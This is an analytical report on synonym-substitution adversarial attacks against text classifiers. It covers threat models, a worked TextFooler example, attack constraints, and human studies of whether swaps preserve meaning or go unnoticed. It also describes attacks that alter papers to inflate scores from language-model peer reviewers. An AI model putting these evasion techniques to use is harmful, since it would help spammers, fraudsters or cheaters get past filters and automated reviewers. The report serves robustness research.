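# Imperceptible word substitution as a threat model for text robustness

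## What does a synonym-swap test assume about the attacker?

A text classifier is a program that labels a piece of writing, for example as spam or legitimate mail, a favourable or unfavourable review, or world news or sport. Some people have reason to get round such programs, so researchers test their robustness, meaning whether the label stays correct when somebody deliberately changes the text. One widely used test replaces a few words with synonyms. *TextAttack* (2020), the paper that introduced an open-source library of such tests, gives the example of a review in which "perfect" becomes "spotless". The review's meaning stays the same, but the change flips the label given by a sentiment classifier, which sorts texts into positive and negative. This classifier was built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

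An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately altered or written to make a model err. A *synonym swap*, or word substitution, is one way to create such an input. It replaces a word with another that supposedly means the same, in order to change the model's output. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a documentation page for the natural language processing (NLP) library TextAttack, distinguishes perturbations, which are altered versions of ordinary inputs, from the wider class of adversarial examples, which also includes texts written from scratch to fool the model. Synonym-swap tests cover only perturbations.

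A *threat model* specifies what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows, and which changes are allowed. The goal can be any wrong label or one particular wrong label. Knowledge can range from full access to the model's internals, through access to its confidence scores, to *decision-only access*, where the attacker sees only the label. An attacker who knows which defence is in place and designs around it carries out an *adaptive attack*. *Constraints*, such as a minimum similarity score, define the allowed changes, and all the altered versions of a text that satisfy them make up its *perturbation set*. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) formalise this in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. Given a model $F$ and a text $x$ that it classifies correctly, the attacker searches for an altered text $x_{adv}$ that meets a goal $G(F, x_{adv})$ and satisfies every constraint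 $C_1(x, x_{adv}), \dots, C_n(x, x_{adv})$.

The TextAttack page also gives results for an attack on 200 sentences from film reviews. (It used misspellings, but the arithmetic is the same for synonyms.) The model already got 43 of them wrong, so the developers attacked only the other 157, and the attack flipped 128 predictions. The *attack success rate* is 128 out of 157, or 81.5%. The model still classified 29 sentences correctly, so its accuracy under attack is 29 out of 200, or 14.5%. In practice, researchers use accuracy under attack to estimate *robust accuracy*, the share of texts that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change. An attack can miss a damaging change, so accuracy under attack can overstate robust accuracy but never understate it. Only a *certificate*, a proof that no change in the perturbation set alters the prediction on a given text, rules out a missed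 change for that text.

### From pixels to words

The requirement that a change go unnoticed came from research on images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a "hardly perceptible" change to a picture could make a neural network mislabel it. They found the change by maximising the network's prediction error. The same change could fool a second network trained on a different part of the data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described such changes as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations".

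For images, a small change has an exact meaning. A picture is a grid of numbers, so a researcher can alter each number slightly, measure the total change as a distance $\|x - \tilde{x}\|$ between the original $x$ and the altered version $\tilde{x}$, and cap that distance at some small value $\varepsilon$. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses this definition, starting from two pictures that look identical to the human eye and lie a very small distance apart. The cap hides the change and also preserves the correct label, since a panda with a trace of noise on it is still a panda. Nobody has to look at the altered picture to label it.

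Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, applied the image definition to text almost unchanged. They defined an adversarial text as the original plus an "imperceptible perturbation" whose size stays below $\varepsilon$. Taken literally, the formula requires subtracting one word from another. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can. Language models represent words as lists of numbers, but a small change to those numbers generally doesn't produce another word. Ren and colleagues therefore defined a small change in practice as one that introduces no misspellings, keeps the grammar correct, and doesn't significantly shift the meaning. Two attacks from the following year used similar language. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, required examples "imperceptible to human judges", and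 Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, described adversarial examples as "indiscernible by humans".

In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) explain that an adversarial image only has to fool the classifier and look like the original. They require adversarial text to also be fluent and keep its original label, because closeness to the original doesn't guarantee either in text. Replacing "amazing" with "awful" changes only one word, but any decent sentiment classifier will correctly change its output. Without the label condition, attacking a sentiment classifier would be trivial.

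A swap can meet one of these conditions and break another. Morris and colleagues sort constraints on text into four groups (meaning, grammar, overlap of characters, and absence of suspicion) and show how to break each by altering a line of Shakespeare. "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" changes the meaning but leaves the grammar intact. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning, but a reader may suspect that somebody has tampered with it. They also show that a swap can preserve the meaning and still change the correct label. If the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the label from Modern to Early Modern.

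Readers can always tell two different strings of words apart if they look closely enough, so "imperceptible" has to mean something looser for text. In this report, a change is *imperceptible* if a reader does not notice it even when comparing the altered text with the original, and *unsuspicious* if the altered text looks normal to a reader who does not have the original. A change is *valid* if human judges find that the altered text keeps the meaning that matters.

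### One attack, step by step

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which the two BERT-based attacks above both took as their point of comparison. Suppose that a sentiment classifier receives this review:

*The plot is thin, but the acting is superb and the ending moved me.*

The classifier labels it positive with a confidence of 0.94. (The review and all the scores attached to it are invented.)

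The attack begins by finding out which words the label depends on. It deletes each word in turn, submits what is left, and records how far the confidence in the original label falls. In symbols, the importance of a word $w$ in a text $X$ with label $Y$ is

$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w}),$$

where $F_Y$ is the model's confidence in $Y$ and $X_{\setminus w}$ is the text without the word. (If the deletion by itself flips the label, the formula adds the gain in confidence for the new label.) Without "superb" the confidence drops to 0.61, so that word scores 0.33. Without "moved" it drops to 0.82, for a score of 0.12. Deleting "thin" raises the confidence, so "thin" goes to the bottom. The attack ignores stop words such as "the" and "but", since changing those tends to wreck the grammar.

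It then takes the top word, "superb", and lists up to fifty candidate replacements whose word vectors are close to its own. A word vector is a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The attack measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. A part-of-speech check then removes "superbly", because an adverb cannot replace an adjective. A second model converts the whole sentence into a vector before and after the swap, and the attack drops any candidate that changes this vector too much. In this example, this removes "lofty" and leaves "outstanding", "magnificent" and "wondrous".

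Each survivor goes into the sentence, and each sentence goes to the classifier. The confidence comes back as 0.90, 0.79 and 0.66. None of these flips the label, so the attack keeps the most damaging swap, "wondrous", and moves on to "moved". Here "stirred" brings the confidence to 0.57, "shifted" to 0.46 and "displaced" to 0.41. Two candidates now flip the label, and the rule is to keep whichever of them leaves the sentence vector closest to the original. The result is:

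*The plot is thin, but the acting is wondrous and the ending shifted me.*

The classifier labels this negative. The attack changed two of fourteen words and queried the model 21 times: once for the original, 14 times for the deletions and six times for the swaps.

"Shifted me" is a poor substitute for "moved me", and the error is typical of the method, because a table with one vector per word cannot distinguish that word's senses. Published examples vary in quality. Jin and colleagues show "impossibly contrived situations" becoming "impossibly engineered circumstances", a change a reader could easily miss. Garg and Ramakrishnan show TextFooler turning a diner's praise into "Our server was tremendous and we assumed faultless services".

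The procedure worked very well by its own measure on the models of its day. On sentence-length film reviews, Jin and colleagues cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words. Much of that drop depended on the ranking step. When they chose the words to replace at random and kept everything else the same, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

### Four attacks and their constraints

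Later attacks kept the same steps of ranking, proposing, filtering and swapping, but changed how they were done. PWWS, by Ren and colleagues, draws its candidates from WordNet, a large hand-built dictionary of English word relations. For each word, it picks the synonym that most lowers the classifier's probability for the correct label, then orders the swaps by the size of that drop multiplied by a weight for the original word's importance. The published version also replaces names of people, places or organisations with other names of the same type.

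BERT-Attack and BAE get candidate words from BERT, which was trained to predict hidden words. BAE hides the original word and collects the most likely predictions. BERT-Attack leaves the word in place, because if "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" is an equally fluent prediction. Both methods can still produce words that fit the context but reverse the meaning, such as "bad" for "good" in "the food was good". To limit this, BERT-Attack filters out antonyms in sentiment tasks, and BAE applies a sentence-similarity threshold. The table omits BAE's variants that insert new words.

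*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) lists the settings researchers commonly use for all four attacks in the TextAttack library. The table follows that list and adds the part-of-speech checks from the library's code.

| Attack | Where the candidate words come from | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 nearest words in a vector space tuned for synonyms | Word similarity at least 0.5; sentence similarity at least 0.878; same part of speech, though nouns and verbs may replace each other |
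| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | No similarity constraint |
| BERT-Attack | 48 likeliest words according to BERT | Sentence similarity at least 0.2; at most 40% of words changed |
| BAE (replacement only) | 50 likeliest words according to BERT | Sentence similarity at least 0.936; same part of speech, with the same exception |

These thresholds are less settled than a table makes them look. Jin and colleagues give a word-similarity threshold of 0.7, but according to a comment in TextAttack's code, the program they released uses 0.5. That program also omits a division by π when it compares sentences, so a nominal sentence-similarity threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.878. Garg and Ramakrishnan built on the same program, so TextAttack converts their stated 0.8 to 0.936. TextAttack's recipes for both attacks compare sentences only within a fifteen-word window around the swap and skip the comparison for shorter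 texts, so the invented fourteen-word review above would face no sentence check. Li and colleagues told TextAttack's developers that they had varied BERT-Attack's threshold by dataset, from 0.4–0.7 for long film reviews down to 0–0.2 for short sentence pairs. TextAttack uses 0.2 for every dataset.

These choices strongly affect reported success rates. Hauser and colleagues ran the attacks against the same BERT classifiers and found that BERT-Attack succeeded on 79% of news items and 93% of restaurant and business reviews. BAE, which chooses from nearly the same words but applies a much stricter sentence-similarity threshold, succeeded on 14% and 32%. An attack success rate therefore reflects both the model and the constraints, and means little without knowing the constraints.

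### What the procedure takes as given

A synonym-swap attack measures distance from an original text at every step. The test assumes an attacker who already has a finished text, knows that the classifier would label it correctly, and wants to keep nearly all of its words. TextAttack skips any input that the model already gets wrong. A spammer who keeps writing new messages until one gets through has no such original. The successful message is still an adversarial example, but it lies outside every perturbation set that the test covers.

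The constraints also assume a reader who would object to a visible change, but it is often unclear who that reader is. Someone scrolling past a film review has no earlier version to compare it with, so the sensible requirement would be that the text look unsuspicious. Strict imperceptibility protects the attacker against a reader who has both versions. Morris and colleagues point out that the constraints needed depend on the setting. A student who alters a plagiarised paper to fool a plagiarism checker has to keep it grammatical, and a sentence that passes in a small child's homework may look odd in an academic paper. Readers of illegally shared PDF files may tacitly side with the uploader, knowing that somebody has altered the document and not caring as long as the meaning survives. The alterations then have to preserve the meaning but need not escape suspicion.

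None of the four attacks needs the model's internals, which makes them sound realistic, but all of them need its confidence scores. In the worked example, all fourteen single-word deletions leave the label positive, so an attacker who sees only labels would not learn which word to change first. Xu and colleagues object to TextFooler on these grounds, since in a more realistic setting the classifier may reveal only its labels. PWWS as published also needs a dataset with the correct labels in advance for its name swaps, and TextAttack drops the name swaps for that reason.

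The test also assumes that the attacker can query the model many times. Against BERT classifiers, Jin and colleagues report an average of 166 queries for review sentences of about 20 words, 1,134 for reviews of about 215 words and 4,403 for news articles of about 885 words. Li and colleagues reduced the average to 454 for the longer reviews and 1,558 for the news articles. Both groups treat these counts as a measure of efficiency, but the counts could determine whether the attack is possible against a live service that limits submissions or flags accounts that send hundreds of near-identical messages.

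The usual goal is also loose, since any wrong label counts as a success. A real attacker would normally care about the direction of the error. On a fake-news dataset, Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the classifier label real news as fake and much harder to do the reverse, which is what somebody spreading false stories would want. An average over both directions hides this difference.

### Three disputes to keep apart

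Some critics accept the attacks' own standard, that a swap should preserve meaning, but dispute that the swaps meet it. Morris and colleagues give an example in which TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, which is hard to call a mistake. If many successful swaps are like this, as human judgements in that paper and in one by Hauser and colleagues suggest, then high success rates are partly due to bad synonyms. Stricter constraints could in principle fix this, but fewer attacks would succeed.

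A synonym-swap test assumes that attackers have an original text to preserve, a reader to deceive and access to the model's scores. Whether this is true of spammers, fraudsters and people who post banned material is an empirical question, and perfect synonyms would not make it true. If people who evade filters mostly write new text, or change it in ways that everyone can see, a model could pass the test and still fail against them.

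The test can also be defended even if no real attacker works like this. A classifier that changes its label when "perfect" becomes "spotless" has a defect, whoever finds it, and a fixed perturbation set lets researchers compare models and prove things about them. Jin and colleagues also used their adversarial examples as extra training data, which modestly raised accuracy under attack on the film-review sentences, from 11.5% to 18.7%. This defence still requires valid swaps, because the flipped label would not reveal a defect if "spotless" did not mean "perfect" in that review.

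## Do synonym swaps keep the meaning, and do readers notice them?

Very few people checked the altered texts in the original evaluations of the four attacks. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) counts two judges for TextFooler, three each for BERT-Attack and BAE, and six for PWWS. Later studies used more judges or more pointed questions, and most reported much worse results for the attacks. But these studies did not all measure the same thing. A swap can spoil a sentence without changing its label, and a reader can overlook a swap that reverses the meaning.

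### Ratings of meaning

Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler and GeneticAttack, an older method that recombines altered texts over many rounds and keeps the most damaging ones. They showed judges film and business reviews before and after a successful attack, and asked them to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Both methods averaged below the researchers' pass mark of 4 ("agree"), with TextFooler at 3.28, close to "not sure", and GeneticAttack at 2.70.

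They also ran both versions of each text through LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker. It found more errors in the altered version for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Their abstract gives a figure of 38%, which matches TextFooler's average over five datasets, where the figures range from 20.1% to 61.2%. Some of the errors are ones people rarely make. Across 3,115 altered texts, the checker found 123 cases of "to" followed by the wrong verb form, as in "want to knew", compared with two in the originals.

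Hauser and colleagues took 100 swaps from each of the four attacks and showed crowdworkers an eleven-word fragment before and after each swap, with the changed word highlighted. Five workers rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that each swap preserved the fragment's meaning. The share of swaps with an average rating above 5 ("somewhat agree") was 24% for TextFooler, 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE.

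Most attacks change several words, so Hauser and colleagues needed a way to get from single swaps to whole texts. They called an attack valid only if every swap in it is valid, and estimated the share of valid attacks as

$$p(A_{val}) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} p(i)\, p(P_{val})^i,$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that change exactly $i$ words, $N$ is the largest number of changes allowed, and $p(P_{val})$ is the chance that a single swap is valid. For TextFooler that chance is 0.24. An attack with one swap is then valid 24% of the time, an attack with two swaps 5.8% of the time ($0.24^2$), and an attack with three swaps 1.4% of the time ($0.24^3$). At ten swaps practically nothing is left, and ten is roughly the average number of words that TextFooler changed on AG News, a collection of short news items sorted into four topics. Nearly all the valid attacks must therefore come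 from the few texts where one or two swaps were enough. Adding up the terms gives about 4% valid attacks for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. This is the source of the claim that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks do not preserve the meaning.

The formula assumes that the swaps in a text are independent, which Hauser and colleagues admit is false. They think the true figures are probably even lower. Most of the attacks pick the mildest swap last, so the earlier swaps tend to be worse than average, and a reader who has met several odd words is less likely to accept the whole text.

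The formula may undercount valid attacks. Some sentences have good synonyms available and others don't, so good swaps probably cluster in the same texts. If 24 of 100 three-swap attacks contained only good swaps and the other 76 only bad ones, a sample of single swaps would still come out 24% valid, but 24 attacks would be valid instead of the one or two the formula predicts. Real attacks presumably fall somewhere between this case and the formula's prediction. The 96–99% figure is therefore a rough estimate from 400 highlighted fragments, and nobody in that study rated a complete altered text.

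Small changes in the wording of the question also change raters' answers a lot. In a first trial, many of Hauser's workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentences, so the researchers had to add a note explaining what they meant. Morris and colleagues had already warned against asking whether two texts are "similar", since two long texts that differ in one word look similar even if that word is crucial. Highlighting the changed word probably lowers ratings, because it makes people consider shades of meaning they would overlook in ordinary reading.

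### Where the bad synonyms come from

PWWS takes its candidates from WordNet, which groups synonyms by sense, but it pools the synonyms for all of a word's senses. For "recommend", WordNet lists "commend" under the sense of speaking well of something, and "urge" and "advocate" under the sense of pushing for something. PWWS therefore allows "I highly recommend it" to become "I highly urge it". In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined 26,600 words that PWWS had changed in AG News items. They found that 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense and 75.4% were synonyms in a wrong sense. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word.

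Attacks that use word vectors or BERT start with worse candidates. For words that TextFooler had changed, Chiang and Lee used three methods to list 30 candidates each and compared the lists with WordNet. The vector space tuned for synonyms supplied an average of 0.22 synonyms of the right sense per list, or about one in every five lists. BERT supplied 0.14 when it could see the original word and 0.08 when it couldn't. On average, at least 27 of the 30 candidates were neither synonyms in any sense, nor antonyms, nor forms of the original word.

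WordNet is a strict test of meaning, and this analysis used no human raters. A replacement can work in a sentence without being a listed synonym, and the program that assigned a sense to each original word can choose the wrong one. The result for PWWS agrees fairly well with human judgements, since Hauser's workers accepted 13% of its swaps. WordNet seems too strict for TextFooler. The workers accepted 24% of its swaps, but the attack's filters had already removed many bad candidates, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable.

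Chiang and Lee tested how well the filters reject bad candidates. They scored the word-similarity filter on how well it separates right-sense synonyms from other kinds of words, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The filter scored 0.98 against antonyms, 0.627 against synonyms in the wrong sense, and 0.433 against other forms of the same word. The last score is low because "recommends" is closer to "recommend" than a true synonym is. The sentence-similarity filter did worse. Replacing up to ten words of a news item with random common words left the similarity at roughly 0.80 or more, and antonyms scored about as high as synonyms. Many attacks set their similarity threshold at 0.85 or lower.

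LanguageTool also misses many verb errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 sentences that it had passed as correct and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence to a wrong form. LanguageTool reported 0.97 errors per sentence.

### Whether readers notice

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the largest study of this question, with 378 adults and more than 3,000 texts. They applied nine word-swap attacks, including the four described earlier, to film and business reviews of up to 50 words. Each participant first read five altered and five original texts, one at a time, without seeing two versions of the same text. For each text, they said whether the review was positive or negative, how clear it was, and whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. The last question tested whether the text seemed suspicious. Participants later tried to pick out the changed words, and then compared altered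 texts with their originals.

Readers suspected 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals. When they suspected an altered text, they correctly marked 45.3% of the changed words. At these suspicion rates, they would correctly sort about 69% of texts in a shuffled, half-and-half mix of altered and original texts, where guessing would give 50%. Three years earlier, Morris and colleagues ran that kind of test on TextFooler's film-review sentences, and readers sorted 69.2% correctly. The two studies used different readers and partly different attacks, so their similar results are some reason to trust the figure.

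The studies seem to contradict each other on whether synonym swaps keep the meaning. In the table below, the first two columns of figures come from Hauser and colleagues and the last two from Dyrmishi and colleagues.

| Attack | Single swaps that workers accepted | Estimated share of valid attacks | Altered texts that readers labelled correctly | Altered texts that readers suspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
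| TextFooler | 24% | about 4% | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 13% | just under 4% | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | under 2% | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| BAE | 3% | about 1% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Original texts | – | – | 88.8% | 21.4% |

One study's measure counts about 4% of TextFooler's attacks as valid. By the other's, about 86% of the texts it altered keep their label, which is not significantly below the rate for unaltered reviews. The studies used different texts, but I think most of the gap comes from the different questions asked.

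Hauser's workers judged whether a highlighted word meant the same, while Dyrmishi's participants judged whether a review was positive or negative. TextFooler rarely changes a review's sentiment, so it suits an attacker who only needs a negative review to stay negative. But one wrong noun could ruin a specific false claim that an attacker wants to spread, and a question about sentiment would not detect that. BAE does badly on both measures. Readers recovered the original sentiment of its texts 55.4% of the time, barely better than chance, so a classifier that changes its label on such a text has often not made a mistake.

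Dyrmishi and colleagues also report that people misclassified 28% of the altered texts and 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points.

The suspicion figures are probably too high for everyday reading. The questionnaire first told respondents that a program may have replaced some words, a warning that people don't get when they scroll through reviews. The sample also leaned towards heavily altered texts, and Dyrmishi and colleagues found that suspicion rises with the number of changes. About a third of the judgements on TextFooler in the first part concerned texts in the top band, with up to 40% of the words changed, whereas TextFooler's own developers reported an average of 16.7% on film-review sentences.

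The grammar results from this study need caution. Participants apparently reported fewer grammar errors in texts that they suspected and in texts with more changes. Among the attacks, BERT-Attack had the fewest reported errors when people read its texts alone but the most when they saw the originals alongside. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that grammar has little to do with suspicion. But in the first part of the questionnaire, participants answered whether the text *respects* grammar rules, so a "yes" there means no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as an error, correcting it would remove all three oddities, and grammar would be linked to suspicion. The clarity ratings don't have this problem. Participants suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they rated "not clear" and 25.5% of those they rated "very clear".

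The best evidence that swaps can go unnoticed comes from much longer texts. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) altered research papers so that language models acting as peer reviewers would score them higher, then tested 31 master's and PhD students. In one task, the students saw a clean paper beside an altered one and had to say which was which. In the other, they saw only an altered paper, knew it was altered and by what method, and had to find the altered paragraph. With BERT-Attack, 72% of the answers to the first task were "can't distinguish", and the students who did choose were right 50% of the time. Only 8% found the paragraph in the second task. With TextFooler, 63% of those who chose were right and 26% found the paragraph. Misspellings were far easier to find, at 96%.

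The 50% figure is weak evidence. The published percentages fit 29 responses per attack, which would mean that about eight students chose a paper in the BERT-Attack comparison, four of them correctly. The 72% who gave up and the 8% who found the paragraph are better evidence because those figures rest on more answers.

These results don't conflict with those of Dyrmishi and colleagues, because the changes were much sparser and so easier to miss. Lin and colleagues let the attacks change at most the 50 most important words in a whole paper, while TextFooler often changes several words in a single sentence.

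A swap that goes unnoticed can also change the meaning. Lin and colleagues give an example in which BERT-Attack changes "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery". The sentence still reads naturally but now makes the opposite claim about the model. In their TextFooler example, "the model can also be used" becomes "the paragon can also be used". Readers can guess the intended meaning, but they will notice the odd word.

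### What is left of the success rates

Multiplying an attack's success rate by the share of its successes that are valid does not give the share of items that are really vulnerable. In Hauser's tests, TextFooler succeeded on 85% of AG News items and about 4% of its successes were valid, but more than the resulting 3.4% of items may be vulnerable. The attack stops at the first text that flips the label, so an item with an invalid example may also have a valid one. Finding out requires tightening the rules and running the attack again.

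Morris and colleagues used human ratings to choose stricter thresholds. They raised the minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9 and the minimum sentence similarity to 0.98, and added LanguageTool as a filter. Judges then rated the preservation of meaning at 4.06 for long film reviews, 4.18 for film-review sentences and 3.94 for business reviews, the last just short of the pass mark. Readers' accuracy at telling altered sentences from real ones fell from 69.2% to 58.8%. Attack success fell from 85.0–95.1%, depending on the dataset, to 5.3–14.8%.

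Most of the drop in attack success came from the word-similarity threshold. When Morris and colleagues removed that threshold and kept the other two filters, the success rate on film-review sentences rose from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the grammar checker instead raised it only to 11.6%.

Hauser and colleagues raised the thresholds in steps, again with TextFooler against BERT:

| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Success on AG News | Success on Yelp reviews |
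|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 7.5% | 11.1% |

The second row uses TextFooler's usual thresholds, yet the attack succeeds on AG News 25.0% of the time, compared with 85.0% for the standard version. The 60-percentage-point gap comes from an implementation detail that most readers of a success rate would never hear about. The standard version checks each new text against the version just before it, so a text can drift far from the original in small steps. Hauser and colleagues checked every version against the original.

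It is less clear how far to trust the low success rates of 5% to 15%. Hauser and colleagues object that the thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 reject many swaps that people accept, in which case these rates understate the problem. Chiang and Lee's results suggest that the rates may instead overstate it, because the stricter attack often succeeds by putting verbs into the wrong form, which scores high on similarity and which LanguageTool tends to miss. Morris and colleagues report that none of the stricter attack's texts contain new grammatical errors, but they measured this with the checker that had already filtered the texts. A more thorough search doesn't seem to change much. Under the strict rules, GeneticAttack's search method succeeded on 12.0% of film-review sentences and TextFooler's on 10.6%, although GeneticAttack's used about 160 times as many queries.

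Some small, meaning-preserving changes fool BERT, probably on about one text in ten. That is a guess from two studies of one model family, both of which used automatic thresholds in place of human judgement.

Hauser and colleagues report an even lower figure, but it deserves less weight. Their defence trains the classifier on texts with randomly replaced words. Then, for each new text, it classifies eight copies with 40% of the words swapped at random and adds up the scores. Together, the two steps cut TextFooler's success on AG News from 85.0% to 3.9%. Training alone cut it only to 52.4%, so most of the drop came from the random copies. The researchers tested those copies only on altered texts that the attack had built against the classifier without them. A real attacker would query the whole system and could keep searching for a text that survives the random copies. Hauser and colleagues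 acknowledge this and expect that the attack would still struggle because random answers make it hard to rank the words, but they didn't test it.

### Swaps from newer models

The attacks discussed so far choose words with tools from 2020 or earlier. A current language model should choose much better synonyms, since it can read the whole sentence and pick the right sense. Some attacks already use one. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) tells a language model to replace words with synonyms while keeping the meaning, and repeats the request until the altered text produces an error, up to twenty times.

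The closest human evidence concerns paraphrases. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), people and language models rewrote personal statements to mislead a classifier that separates truthful statements from deceptive ones. A separate group of 349 people judged whether each rewrite followed realistically from a three-sentence summary of the original. The human rewrites did worse than the original statements, and the researchers dropped the 70 lowest-rated of 293. They did not need to drop any of the models' rewrites. This is a lenient test, because a summary leaves out most of the details that a bad synonym would damage. Still, it suggests that invalid rewrites are a fault of older tools that an attacker with a modern model can avoid.

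Word-by-word attacks have not obviously improved. Human judges found that 7% of the texts produced by the attack on misinformation classifiers in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) kept their meaning. *LBA* (2026), which introduces an attack for decision-only access, uses GPT-4o as the judge. A rival method, HQA-Attack, scored between 13% and 50% on the paper's fluency measure, depending on the dataset. Model judgments are easy to collect, but given how the sentence-similarity filters performed, it would be good to check them against human judgments.

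### How to read an old success rate

On the evidence above, a careful reader would reject most of the altered texts behind a 90% success rate from 2020.

Loose constraints distort comparisons between attacks even more than they distort the success rates themselves. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's because its constraints were looser. When Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under TextFooler's constraints, GeneticAttack's succeeded more often, by 95.0% to 91.1%.

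Hauser and colleagues found that the words TextFooler inserted into AG News items had appeared a median of 18 times in the training data, against 736 times for the words they replaced. A defence can therefore do much better against TextFooler by handling rare words better, without being any safer against a good synonym. Morris and colleagues retrained BERT on film-review sentences altered by TextFooler, and separately on sentences altered by the stricter attack. They found no significant gain in robustness from either, contrary to the modest gain reported in the TextFooler paper.

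Researchers still use these attacks. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) tests a new defence against TextFooler, PWWS and TextBugger, which also misspells words, and gives as its reason the TextAttack library's limited support for newer methods. A 2025 result obtained this way has the same problems as the 2020 attacks unless the defence's developers tighten the constraints or have people read the altered texts.

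## Do real attackers need their changes to go unnoticed?

Readers notice many synonym swaps, but that matters only to attackers who are worse off when it happens. A student who disguises a copied essay is in trouble if an odd word makes the teacher suspicious. Somebody who posts abuse under a news story usually doesn't mind if readers notice a misspelled word, as long as they understand it.

### How much an attacker may change

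*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts attackers by how much freedom they have in choosing what to submit. Its examples come mostly from images and audio, but the scheme works for text too. The table lists the paper's five levels from strictest to loosest, and the last column adds a text example for each.

| What the attacker may do | Example from Gilmer and colleagues | Example for text |
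|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change: alter a given input so that nobody can tell | None that they found compelling | A synonym swap that nobody notices, even beside the original |
| Content-preserving change: alter a given input in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match illegally | Reposting a banned article with obvious misspellings |
| Non-suspicious input: submit anything that looks real to a person | Wearing a disguise past face recognition and security guards | A fake product review |
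| Content-constrained input: submit anything that carries a certain kind of content | Email spam, malware | A scam offer in any wording |
| Unconstrained input: submit anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face | An essay that only a program will mark |

An attacker limited to indistinguishable or content-preserving changes has to start from an input that somebody else chose, while other attackers can start from any input. Synonym-swap tests start from a dataset text, and their stated aim is imperceptibility, so their rules as stated belong in the top row, for indistinguishable changes. Going by the human ratings, the altered texts belong at best in the row below, for content-preserving changes, and many don't preserve the content.

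Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need indistinguishable changes, and found no convincing one. They agree that subtlety often helps, since it can give an attacker deniability or let an attack work for longer before anyone notices. But an attacker who can't find an invisible change can make a visible one, or start from a different input, and still succeed.

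Research on defences mostly assumed the strictest level anyway. Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers with the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random input, may shift it by no more than a small distance, and wins if the model errs. They called these "abstract, toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern". They also compared the papers' motivating stories with what a sensible criminal would do. In one popular story, somebody slightly alters a stop sign to confuse self-driving cars. Knocking the sign over is easier, takes no knowledge of machine learning, and always works. In another, a forger alters a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger amount. The machine keeps a picture of the cheque, so a bank teller who looks at it will see that the amount is wrong.

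The same paper describes an attack that involves no alteration. The attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model makes one of its usual mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a spam filter misses 5% of spam messages and that its mistakes are independent, which real mistakes are not. A spammer who sends 20 different messages then gets at least one through with probability $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. A proof that no synonym swap can change the label of a correctly classified message would not prevent this. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and warn that any defence that raises the ordinary error rate makes it easier. The attack is less useful to a spammer who needs one particular message to get through, a distinction that spam researchers had already drawn.

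Ian Goodfellow, who had helped to start the study of small perturbations, co-wrote the paper but disagreed with part of it. In his view, the number of mistakes a model could make usually matters less for security than whether the mistakes are easy to find, whether other models share them, and whether an attacker can repeat them. A model could be very accurate on ordinary inputs and still have one type of mistake that a simple procedure finds every time. By that standard, synonym swaps would be worth worrying about if a search that takes little computation reliably found good ones. Under the strict rules of Morris and colleagues, TextFooler succeeded roughly 5% to 15% of the time, so the word-by-word searches of that period, at least, don't look very reliable.

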